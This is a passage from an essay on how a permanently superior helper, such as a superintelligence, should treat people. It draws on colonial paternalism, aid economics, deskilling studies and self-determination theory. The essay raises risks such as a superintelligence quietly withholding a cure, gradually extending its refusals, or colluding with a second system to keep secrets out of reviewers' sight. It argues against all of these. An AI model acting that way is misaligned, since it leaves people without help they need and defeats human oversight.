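John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may not force adults to do things for their own good. He made exceptions for children and for "backward" societies whose people he considered in their "nonage", or legal childhood. He wrote that despotism was a legitimate way to govern such societies if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. Mill had just spent 35 years working for the East India Company, which had ruled much of India.

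Mill justified colonial rule as parents justify their authority, by saying it helped those under it develop. After the First World War, the victors wrote a similar justification into a treaty. Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations concerned former German and Ottoman territories whose peoples it described as "not yet able to stand by themselves". It called their well-being a "sacred trust of civilization" and placed them under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations", which had to send annual reports to a commission in Geneva.

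The commission was supposed to protect the inhabitants, but it couldn't inspect the territories. People who wanted to complain had to send their petitions through the government they were complaining about. In its *Resolution on Mandates* (1946), the League's Assembly nevertheless expressed satisfaction with how the League had run the system, and pointed to Iraq's independence. But Britain had kept air bases in Iraq, and its troops occupied the country again in 1941. South Africa, which had received what is now Namibia, refused to give it up, and Namibia became independent only in 1990.

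A ruler who decides when a people is ready for independence can postpone it indefinitely. Graduation from aid, by contrast, has a published income threshold. Colonial rulers also controlled how their colonies were prepared for independence. In 1955 the Belgian academic Jef Van Bilsen proposed making the Congo independent in thirty years, and many Belgian officials thought this was far too fast. When independence came in 1960, fewer than thirty Congolese had university degrees. Belgium, which had run the schools, could have cited this as evidence that the country wasn't ready.

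That December the United Nations (1960) adopted Resolution 1514, which declared that a people's lack of political, economic or educational preparation should never serve as a "pretext for delaying independence". The vote was 89 to none, and nine countries abstained, including Britain, France and Belgium.

Preparation did matter, as the Congo showed when its army mutinied within a week of independence and the country soon fell into civil war. But the resolution's supporters could say that a ruler who had failed to prepare people had no claim to go on ruling them. In another United Nations debate, a delegate argued that territories left without adequate infrastructure should become independent first and then seek international assistance. Foreign engineers and doctors could still help them without governing them. A superintelligence could likewise supply cures forever without having authority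 over the people who took them.

### If the claim of inferiority were true

Other colonial rulers made no promise to leave, because they claimed that the people they ruled were naturally and permanently inferior. The claim was false, and it suited the rulers. In 1863 Satyendranath Tagore became the first Indian to pass the examination for the senior civil service in India, which candidates could sit only in London. More Indians soon passed it. In the 1870s the government lowered the maximum age for candidates from 21 to 19, which made it much harder for Indians to travel to England and prepare in time.

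This history is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that other people will always need a master. But a superintelligence might truthfully say something similar about medicine, and people could check by giving it thousands of patients whom human doctors had failed to help and counting how many recovered. People have established a Go program's superiority in much the same way.

Mill allowed despotism only where it improved people enough for them to govern themselves. His exception wouldn't apply if the gap between ruler and subjects were permanent, because the subjects could never reach that point. A ruler who uses Mill's argument has to claim that his subjects can become able to govern themselves, and then owes them an account of when he will leave.

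Schapiro's point that greater skill gives nobody authority over an adult also holds when the gap in skill is permanent. Sesha will always be less able than nearly everyone she meets, yet nobody thinks this entitles them to take her money or decide that she should never hear music again. Her permanent inferiority makes protecting her more important, since she can't expect to outgrow the people who have power over her. If permanent inferiority doesn't reduce what people owe Sesha, it wouldn't reduce what a superintelligence owed humans.

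Competence at medicine is also different from competence at running people's lives. Doctors can count recoveries, but nobody can run a trial to find out whether Ruth should care more about her own life or about Daniel's discovery. Colonial governments did have better railways, and they often treated this as evidence that they should decide how other people lived.

The comparison with empire is unfair to a well-meaning superintelligence in one respect, because colonial powers took land, labour and taxes, and a superintelligence may have no reason to take any of these. But Mill seems to have sincerely believed that British rule was good for Indians, and his good intentions didn't make him a reliable judge of whether it was.

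Tocqueville, in *Democracy in America*, imagined a government that would watch over people's pleasures and fate with a power that was "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". He thought this power would resemble a parent's authority if it prepared people for adulthood, but it would instead try to keep them in "perpetual childhood". Elsewhere in the book, he described American fathers whose authority weakened as their sons grew up.

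A permanently superior helper can't prepare people to be its equals, but it doesn't have to become the government Tocqueville feared, which keeps its citizens in perpetual childhood. The people it helps are already adults. It would treat them as children if it took over their decisions, but it can help without doing so, for example by publishing a cure for a disease.

### Protections that don't depend on growth

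Graham Morgan can appeal against his treatment order. He can have a lawyer and an advocacy worker, he has chosen someone to represent his interests, and he has written down how he wants people to treat him if he becomes very ill again. These protections are as useful to him in the ninth year as in the first. Future-oriented consent, by contrast, protects a child only if she grows into someone who can judge what her parents did.

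A weaker party can have a voice without getting stronger. Ruth can say she wants the cure, and people who know Sesha can tell which songs she likes. If the helper is honest and willing to listen, this needs no third party. A voice gives little protection against a helper that ignores people or is skilled enough to change what they say they want.

People can also refuse help they don't understand, as a patient can turn down a pill without knowing any chemistry. But someone has to enforce the right to refuse if the helper ignores a refusal. The police can stop a carer who forces pills on a patient, but only something about as powerful as a superintelligence could stop a superintelligence. A right to refuse also wouldn't help Ruth, whose complaint is that the help isn't coming. She would need a right to ask for it and to receive a truthful answer.

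An independent advocate could put the question for her. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) describes an English case in which the Official Solicitor, who represents people who can't conduct their own court cases, acted separately for each of twin sisters. This was sensible because an arrangement that suits one sister may not suit the other. Ruth and Daniel would need separate advocates for the same reason. A human advocate could do much of this work, such as collecting the patients' views and insisting on a reply. But if the superintelligence replied that no cure existed, the advocate couldn't tell whether that was true.

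Outside review matters even when the helper is kind and the person seems happy. In the *Cheshire West* case of 2014, the UK Supreme Court held that people are deprived of their liberty if they live under continuous supervision and control and aren't free to leave, however content they are. The judge Lady Hale wrote that "a gilded cage is still a cage", and thought such people needed a regular independent check on their care. In June 2026 the court effectively dismissed that test, and disability charities reacted with alarm, according to the International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people* (2026). People who no longer count as deprived of liberty can lose the checks that come with that status.

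A reviewer has to be able to find out what the helper did and to make it stop. The League's commission could do neither very well. A judge doesn't need to know how to operate to decide whether a surgeon made a mistake, because she can ask another surgeon. To review a superintelligence's hardest decisions, she would need a different superintelligence, since a copy would probably make the same mistakes and defend them the same way. She would also need a way to enforce her ruling. Even then, if the two machines disagreed, humans would have to decide which one to believe, or let the second machine rule them instead of the first.

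Human reviewers could do some of this alone, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. But they can check only the answers they receive. If a superintelligence published a dangerous drug, doctors would see their patients get worse and could stop using it. If it kept quiet about a drug that treated motor neurone disease, patients would go on dying of the disease as they always had, and doctors would have no reason to suspect anything.

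## Which lessons still apply to a permanently superior helper

A mother stops cutting up her son's food so that he will learn to do it himself. When he is older, she starts knocking before she enters his room because he wants some privacy. If they were going to live together forever, she would have little reason to stop cutting up his food, but she would have just as much reason to knock.

The lessons parents and donors have learned about help rest on different reasons, and a permanent gap in ability removes only some of those reasons. People often reduce these lessons to one piece of advice, which is to help less.

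### Lessons about leaving

Many aid projects have an end date, and their staff do a little less each year until then. This makes sense if the staff have to leave, because local people can take over while someone is still there to correct their mistakes. A permanent helper has no end date, so it would have no reason to withdraw on a timetable, though it could still step back from a task that people wanted to do themselves.

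Donors also treat graduation as a sign of success. This makes sense for teaching people to read, since a teacher has probably failed if her pupils still need her after ten years. It doesn't make sense for supplying water, which people will always need. A water company that judged itself by how few customers it had could improve its score by making the water taste worse. A superintelligence would have the same bad incentive if it measured success by how many people no longer needed it. It would do better to judge its work by how well people were living, as Sesha's carers can.

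Ellerman quotes John Stuart Mill's test for all charity, which is that help should give a person a better hope of succeeding without replacing the person's own labour, skill and prudence. A grant that lets a student stay at university passes the test, but an essay that someone else writes for her fails it. A permanently superior helper would fail it almost every time it did anything useful. Even a vaccine replaces some prudence, since people no longer have to keep away from sick neighbours, but nobody thinks worse of vaccines for that. Mill's test suits the student because she is at university to learn to write essays, but it doesn't suit Ruth, who only wants to get well.

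### Keeping skills in case the helper stops

A helper that intends to stay may still break down, or a war may destroy it. People would then have to do its work themselves, so they have a reason to keep practicing some of the skills it requires.

Take again the helper that produces 10 units a period and the recipient who produces 4 untrained and 10 after training. The training loses 21 units in all, and if the helper never stops, the recipient never recovers them. Now suppose that in each period after the training there is a 1% chance that the helper stops for good. A trained recipient is 6 units a period better off once that has happened, so the expected gain in period *t* after the training is:

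6 × (1 − 0.99^*t*)

The expected gain is only 0.06 units in the first period, but it rises to 0.57 in the tenth, because by then there is nearly a 10% chance that the helper has stopped. If future units count as much as present ones, the expected gains total 20.8 units after 27 periods and 22.3 after 28, so it takes 28 periods for them to make up for the units given up for training. If a period is a year, the training is reasonable insurance against the helper stopping.

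However, skills fade without practice. Suppose people must spend one period in ten practising, and the helper now produces 100 units a period while a trained human still produces 10. Each practice period then loses 90 units, which averages 9 units across all periods. If the helper stops, the skill is worth at most 6 units a period. A helper with a 1% chance of stopping each period lasts about 100 periods on average. People would therefore lose roughly 900 units before it stopped and need 150 periods afterwards to recover them. By then, people who had let the skill lapse could probably have taught it to themselves again.

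Keeping up the skill therefore makes sense only if 4 units is too little to survive on, because then people who have lost the skill won't live long enough to relearn it. This is a good argument for keeping up the skills of growing food, cleaning water and setting broken bones, but not for keeping up every skill people have today.

Not everyone has to practise either. If one person in a hundred keeps a skill and can teach it to the others in an emergency, the average loss falls from 9 units a period to 0.09. The US Naval Academy went back to teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy might interfere with satellite navigation. The navy didn't have to switch off its satellite receivers to do this. Similarly, people could prepare for the loss of a superintelligence by learning to make its cures. Withholding a cure wouldn't prepare them, because they would have nothing to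 use once the superintelligence stopped.

### What help does to skill

How much insurance people need depends on how quickly help weakens their skills. In the experiments in *Children Persist Less When Adults Take Over* (Leonard et al., 2021), an adult took over a hard puzzle from some four- and five-year-olds and taught others how to approach it. The children whose puzzle the adult took over then gave up sooner on a different task than the children who were taught.

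Adults who use AI can react in a similar way. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants worked on problems with an AI assistant that would give them the answers on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone.

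In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of these fraction problems, and people who had never had it solved 74%. This overstated the effect, because some people who couldn't do fractions had passed the screening with the AI's answers. When the researchers screened everyone beforehand in a second experiment, the gap shrank, with scores of 71% and 77%. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the scores were 76% and 89%. The people who had used AI also skipped more problems, though in the second experiment the difference could have been due to chance.

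The kind of help people asked for seems to have affected how well they did later. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have differed in other ways, but they had done no better in the test beforehand.

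*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of help. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school took part over four 90-minute sessions. One group used an ordinary chatbot, another used a version designed for tutoring, and a third had only textbooks and notes. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that the ordinary chatbot raised practice marks by 48% but lowered marks in an exam without AI by 17%. The tutoring version, which gave hints, raised practice marks without lowering exam marks.

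Programmers learning something new show the same split. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Those who could use AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and were not significantly faster. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using AI. Three involved effort to understand, such as asking for explanations, and programmers in these groups averaged between 65% and 86% on the quiz. The other three groups left more of the thinking to the AI and averaged between 24% and 39%. Each group was small, and again people had chosen their own approach.

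Three more studies of programming from autumn 2026 had mixed results. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who used AI with 26 who didn't. Two days later, 41% of the AI users couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), an experiment with at most 35 people, developers worked faster with AI but were then slower at tasks such as finding bugs. But *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that people scored almost the same on a four-point quiz about code with AI (3.22) as without it (3.23). Most people did well, so the quiz may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

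Experienced workers can lose skills too, though the evidence is mixed. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each examined more than 2,000 patients. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Three months after its introduction, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI.

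The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, mentions the season and the mix of patients as possible explanations. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI. The researchers counted growths of at least 5 millimetres and found no significant change between the first stage and the last. Less experienced doctors found growths in more patients while they had AI. This improvement didn't clearly last, but they were no worse than when they started. Some of them did fewer than 30 examinations in the last stage, so a modest loss would have been hard to detect.

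Practice with AI can improve a person's unaided skill. Yao describes a study in which call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant still dealt with customers faster when it went down than they had before they used it. Yao's own research followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Signs of practising with AI were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not significantly among those who had qualified for contests that ban AI. Yao suspects that the qualifiers used AI to support their practice, while ordinary users used it to avoid practising. This is only a plausible reading, because he had to infer who used AI from patterns in their work.

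All these studies measure how well people do without AI, or how long they persist. When the helper is permanently superior, it matters more whether people will ever have to do without it, which none of the studies measure.

The Polish figures show how much the AI's availability matters. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors gain 8.1 points when the AI is on and lose 6 when it is off, patients as a group are better off as long as it is on for more than about 43% of examinations. If it is always on, the lost skill harms nobody. These numbers come from different hospitals, and Pedersen and colleagues note that studies of everyday practice have found smaller benefits. Still, losing a skill is clearly not enough to show that the help was bad.

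Liu and colleagues would reply that people with calculators still need to learn fractions because they need them for algebra. This is a good reason to keep a skill even if the helper never leaves. People who want to understand what a superintelligence tells them, or to choose between its proposals, need to know enough to follow it. Shen and Tamkin similarly worry about programmers who can't read the code they are supposed to check. These are reasons for a helper to explain its answers, and the studies suggest that people who seek explanations keep more of their skill. None of the studies tested what happens when a helper withholds an answer that nobody else has.

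### Helpers that nobody can dismiss

A helper can also make mistakes while it is working normally. Businesses find out about their mistakes when customers complain or leave, and a mayor who ignores potholes may lose an election. The economist William Easterly argued in *The White Man's Burden* (2006) that aid lacks both kinds of pressure. Taxpayers in rich countries pay for a village pump, but the villagers who drink from it are neither paying customers nor voters in those countries. If the pump breaks, they can't dismiss the aid agency, which mainly has to please its funders.

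Easterly therefore admired schemes that had to win people over, such as one in Malawi that sold cheap mosquito nets to mothers through clinics. He feared that people would misuse free nets. But when Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas randomly varied the price in Kenyan clinics, they found that raising it from nothing to 60 US cents cut the share of women who took a net by 60 percentage points (*Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, 2010). Women who got a free net were no less likely to use it than those who paid. Charging was a bad way to find out who wanted a net. But the researchers learned this by watching what the women did, which supports Easterly's broader point that helpers need feedback from the people they help.

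Good intentions don't replace that feedback. Ellerman gives the example of George Pullman, who made railway carriages. He built a model town near Chicago for his workers and supplied what he took to be all the necessities of life. The reformer Jane Addams compared him to King Lear, because he defined other people's needs by his own wishes and overlooked their need to run their own lives. Pullman's workers went on strike in 1894, after he cut their wages but not their rents.

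Pullman misjudged his workers, and they couldn't remove him as their landlord. A superintelligence might judge people far better than he did, but that wouldn't give them any more power over it than his workers had over him. People would never need that power if the superintelligence never made a mistake and never put its own interests first, but they couldn't be sure of this. A long record of successful cures wouldn't prove it, because a helper can be excellent at medicine and still misjudge what people care about.

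So the lesson about accountability applies in practice to every helper, because people can't know that any helper is infallible. Independent advocates could provide some accountability. A choice of helpers would provide more, since Ruth could take her question to a second superintelligence if the first wouldn't answer. But the second would be little use if the two agreed to keep the same secrets, and having two might be dangerous if they fought.

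### Whether it matters if people stop trying

The economist James Buchanan gave a classic argument for refusing help in *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975). In his model, a helper decides whether to help, and a recipient decides whether to work. Each ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | Recipient works | Recipient doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| **Helper helps** | Helper 4, recipient 3 | Helper 3, recipient 4 |
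| **Helper doesn't help** | Helper 2, recipient 2 | Helper 1, recipient 1 |

The helper does better by helping, whatever the recipient does. Helping gets it 4 instead of 2 if he works, and 3 instead of 1 if he doesn't. The recipient knows he will be helped either way, so he stops working, which gets him 4 instead of 3. The helper ends up with 3 instead of the 4 it would get if he worked. It could threaten to help only if he works, but if he still didn't work, carrying out the threat would leave it with 1 instead of 3. Buchanan thought that people had become too soft-hearted to carry out such threats, and that helpers should bind themselves in advance to rules that would sometimes make them refuse to help.

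The dilemma depends on the helper preferring 4 to 3. A human donor has this preference because a recipient who works needs less of the donor's money. A superintelligence that can supply a cure with no effort saves nothing when people also look for one. If it doesn't mind whether the recipient works, both outcomes in the top row are equally good for it. The recipient then gets the outcome he likes best, and nobody loses anything. Once Ruth has a cure, for example, it doesn't matter that she has stopped raising money for research into her disease.

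Effort can still matter when help is free. A man who stops taking precautions against an infection because he knows he can get a cure may infect others before he is cured. A helper also cannot replace some kinds of effort, such as being a good friend to someone. A superintelligence could also believe that work would do a man good even though he would rather not do it. But acting on that belief would mean overruling him for his own benefit, which is hard to justify when he is a competent adult.

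Trials of cash aid have found little or no reduction in work. In 2017 Abhijit Banerjee and three colleagues re-examined seven randomized trials of government cash payments in six developing countries and found no systematic evidence that the payments discouraged work. A later American trial gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. They worked a little over an hour a week less than a comparison group and spent more time on leisure. None of these payments came close to making work unnecessary, so we can't infer from them what people would do if a machine supplied everything. Still, Ellerman's warning that "charity corrupts" looks too strong for help of this size.

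A superintelligence might carry out Buchanan's threats better than a human could, since it could perhaps bind itself never to relent. But it would then have to let some people suffer so that others kept working, and a helper that loses nothing when people relax has no good reason to do this.

### Being in charge and having something to do

Suppose the helper can't break down, never makes mistakes and has no interests of its own. Insurance and accountability would no longer matter, but people would still have authority over their own lives. According to Schapiro, greater skill doesn't entitle anyone to take that authority from them.

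Self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s, holds that people do well when they can meet their psychological needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness (a sense of connection with others). Deci and Ryan define autonomy as acting willingly, which is different from managing without help, so a woman who gladly relies on her doctor still has autonomy. Living without help doesn't guarantee it, since a man who lives alone against his will may lack autonomy.

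The theory began with an experiment that Deci published in 1971. He asked 24 students to solve puzzles with wooden blocks in three sessions, and in the second he paid half of them a dollar for each puzzle they solved. Once the payments stopped, these students spent less of their free time on the puzzles than before he paid them. This experiment was too small to prove much, but in 1999 Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner combined 128 experiments and found that rewards such as money generally reduced people's interest in a task, while praise increased it. Judy Cameron and David Pierce, who had reviewed many of the same experiments, thought that rewards did harm only in limited circumstances.

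Those experiments concern rewards, though, and a superintelligence that published a cure wouldn't be rewarding anyone. A 1976 nursing home study by Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin comes closer. It covered 91 elderly residents on two floors. Residents on one floor heard a talk about their responsibility for themselves, and each could choose a plant to look after. Residents on the other floor heard that the staff were responsible for them, and received plants that the nurses watered. Three weeks later, Langer and Rodin judged from interviews and nurses' ratings that 93% of the first group had improved overall, compared with 21% of the second.

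After eighteen months, 15% of the first group and 30% of the second had died. The result became famous, but Rodin and Langer later published a correction in which they called the difference only marginally significant. The two floors may also have differed in other ways. Both groups kept receiving the same care, and nobody withheld medicine to make the residents feel responsible.

The plants were a small staged problem, since a nurse could easily have watered them. But residents who looked after one had chosen to, and no other resident was worse off as a result. Self-determination theory doesn't require an activity to be necessary. Millions of people enjoy getting better at chess even though a phone can beat them all. A superintelligence could therefore cure every disease and still leave people plenty of room to be competent.

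Another study suggests that a helper should be careful about taking back control it has given people. Richard Schulz let some residents of a retirement home decide when student visitors would come, and at first they did better than residents who had no such control. When Schulz and Barbara Hanusa returned after the visits had ended, those residents had declined sharply. If a superintelligence gave people control over something and later took it away, they might end up worse off than if they had never had it.

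The lesson about valued activity therefore still applies even to a perfect helper, but it doesn't outweigh other people's urgent needs. If Daniel asked, a superintelligence could keep quiet about the answers to questions when leaving them open hurts nobody, but it could not keep quiet about Ruth's cure.

### Help when people ask for it

One simple policy would be to help people whenever they ask and otherwise leave them alone. Ruth could ask for a cure and get it, and people who wanted to work something out for themselves could choose not to ask. Nobody would have to guess what anyone else really wanted.

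People can't ask for help they don't know exists, and those who need it most may be the least likely to ask. A superintelligence could reduce this problem by announcing what it can do. Cases where people ask for something that will hurt them are harder. Yudkowsky didn't think a genie would be helping Fred by granting his lethal wish, but he also wanted friends to accept a person's answer once that person had heard the argument.

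These views are easier to reconcile if we separate refusing help from demanding it. If Fred refuses a cure, the helper can leave him alone. If he demands a potion that will kill him, the helper can decline to make it, as a chemist can, without forcing anything on him. But a helper that may decline dangerous requests has to decide which ones are dangerous, and it could gradually extend its refusals from poison to foods as ordinary as cheese. A policy of helping on request therefore needs some limit on refusals, and the person who asked should at least learn that the helper has refused and why.

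A person's request can also conflict with what they want in the longer run. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, most people with AI asked it for answers, and they did worse afterwards. The researchers conclude that AI should sometimes withhold help. It would be better to let competent adults choose such limits themselves, as Laukkonen and colleagues propose. A student could tell the superintelligence on Monday to give her only hints until her exam on Friday. If she begged for an answer on Wednesday, it could remind her of what she had said, and then let her change her mind.

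### A few rules that everyone can learn

Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence could instead help people by maintaining a small set of universal "background rules" and leaving the details of their lives to them. By rules he meant regular features of the world, like laws of nature. One present rule is that everyone grows old, weakens and dies, which he described as the exact opposite of what he would prefer. The new rules should be few enough for people to learn in a reasonable time, and clear enough for them to predict and use.

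Suppose one rule was that nobody dies of a disease. Ruth would recover without having to ask for help or persuade anyone that she deserved it. Daniel would know what help to expect before he chose a career. The superintelligence wouldn't have to decide case by case whom to rescue, so people could predict its help and plan around it.

Short rules fit some people badly. A woman of ninety-five may want to let her pneumonia take its course, and a rule requiring treatment would keep her alive against her will. An exception for people who refuse treatment would help her, but it would raise questions about parents who refuse for a child and people whose untreated infections could spread. Enough exceptions would make the rules as hard to learn as a tax code, but rules without any would override people's wishes in ways a good helper should avoid.

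Yudkowsky didn't want programmers to build in such rules from the start. He called them guesses and pointed out that they would be harder to remove than to add. People might also prefer a quite different arrangement. He wanted the machine to first work out what people would choose, and to adopt background rules only if people would choose to live under them. This avoids giving a few programmers power over everyone's future, but the rules would be only as good as the machine's extrapolation of what people want.

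Rules and requests can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A rule could ensure that life-saving help reaches people who would never think to ask for it, while letting them refuse it. Requests could handle everything that varies from person to person. People would still disagree about which help the rule should cover.

### The lessons compared

| Lesson | What it rests on | Does it survive? |
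|---|---|---|
| Withdraw help on a timetable | The helper will leave | No |
| Count graduation as success | Recipients should end up not needing the helper | No |
| Keep some skills in reserve | The helper may stop working | Yes, mainly for skills that people need to survive |
| Make sure people can follow the answers | People have to judge and choose between them | Yes |
| Let recipients hold the helper to account | The helper may be wrong or misuse its power | Yes, unless people could know it was infallible |
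| Refuse help so that people keep working | The helper or other people lose when recipients slacken | Rarely, if help is free |
| Don't override a competent person's will | People have authority over their own lives | Yes, even if the helper is infallible |
| Leave room for activities that people value in themselves | Doing something can matter as well as having it done | Yes, but not at the expense of people who urgently need help |
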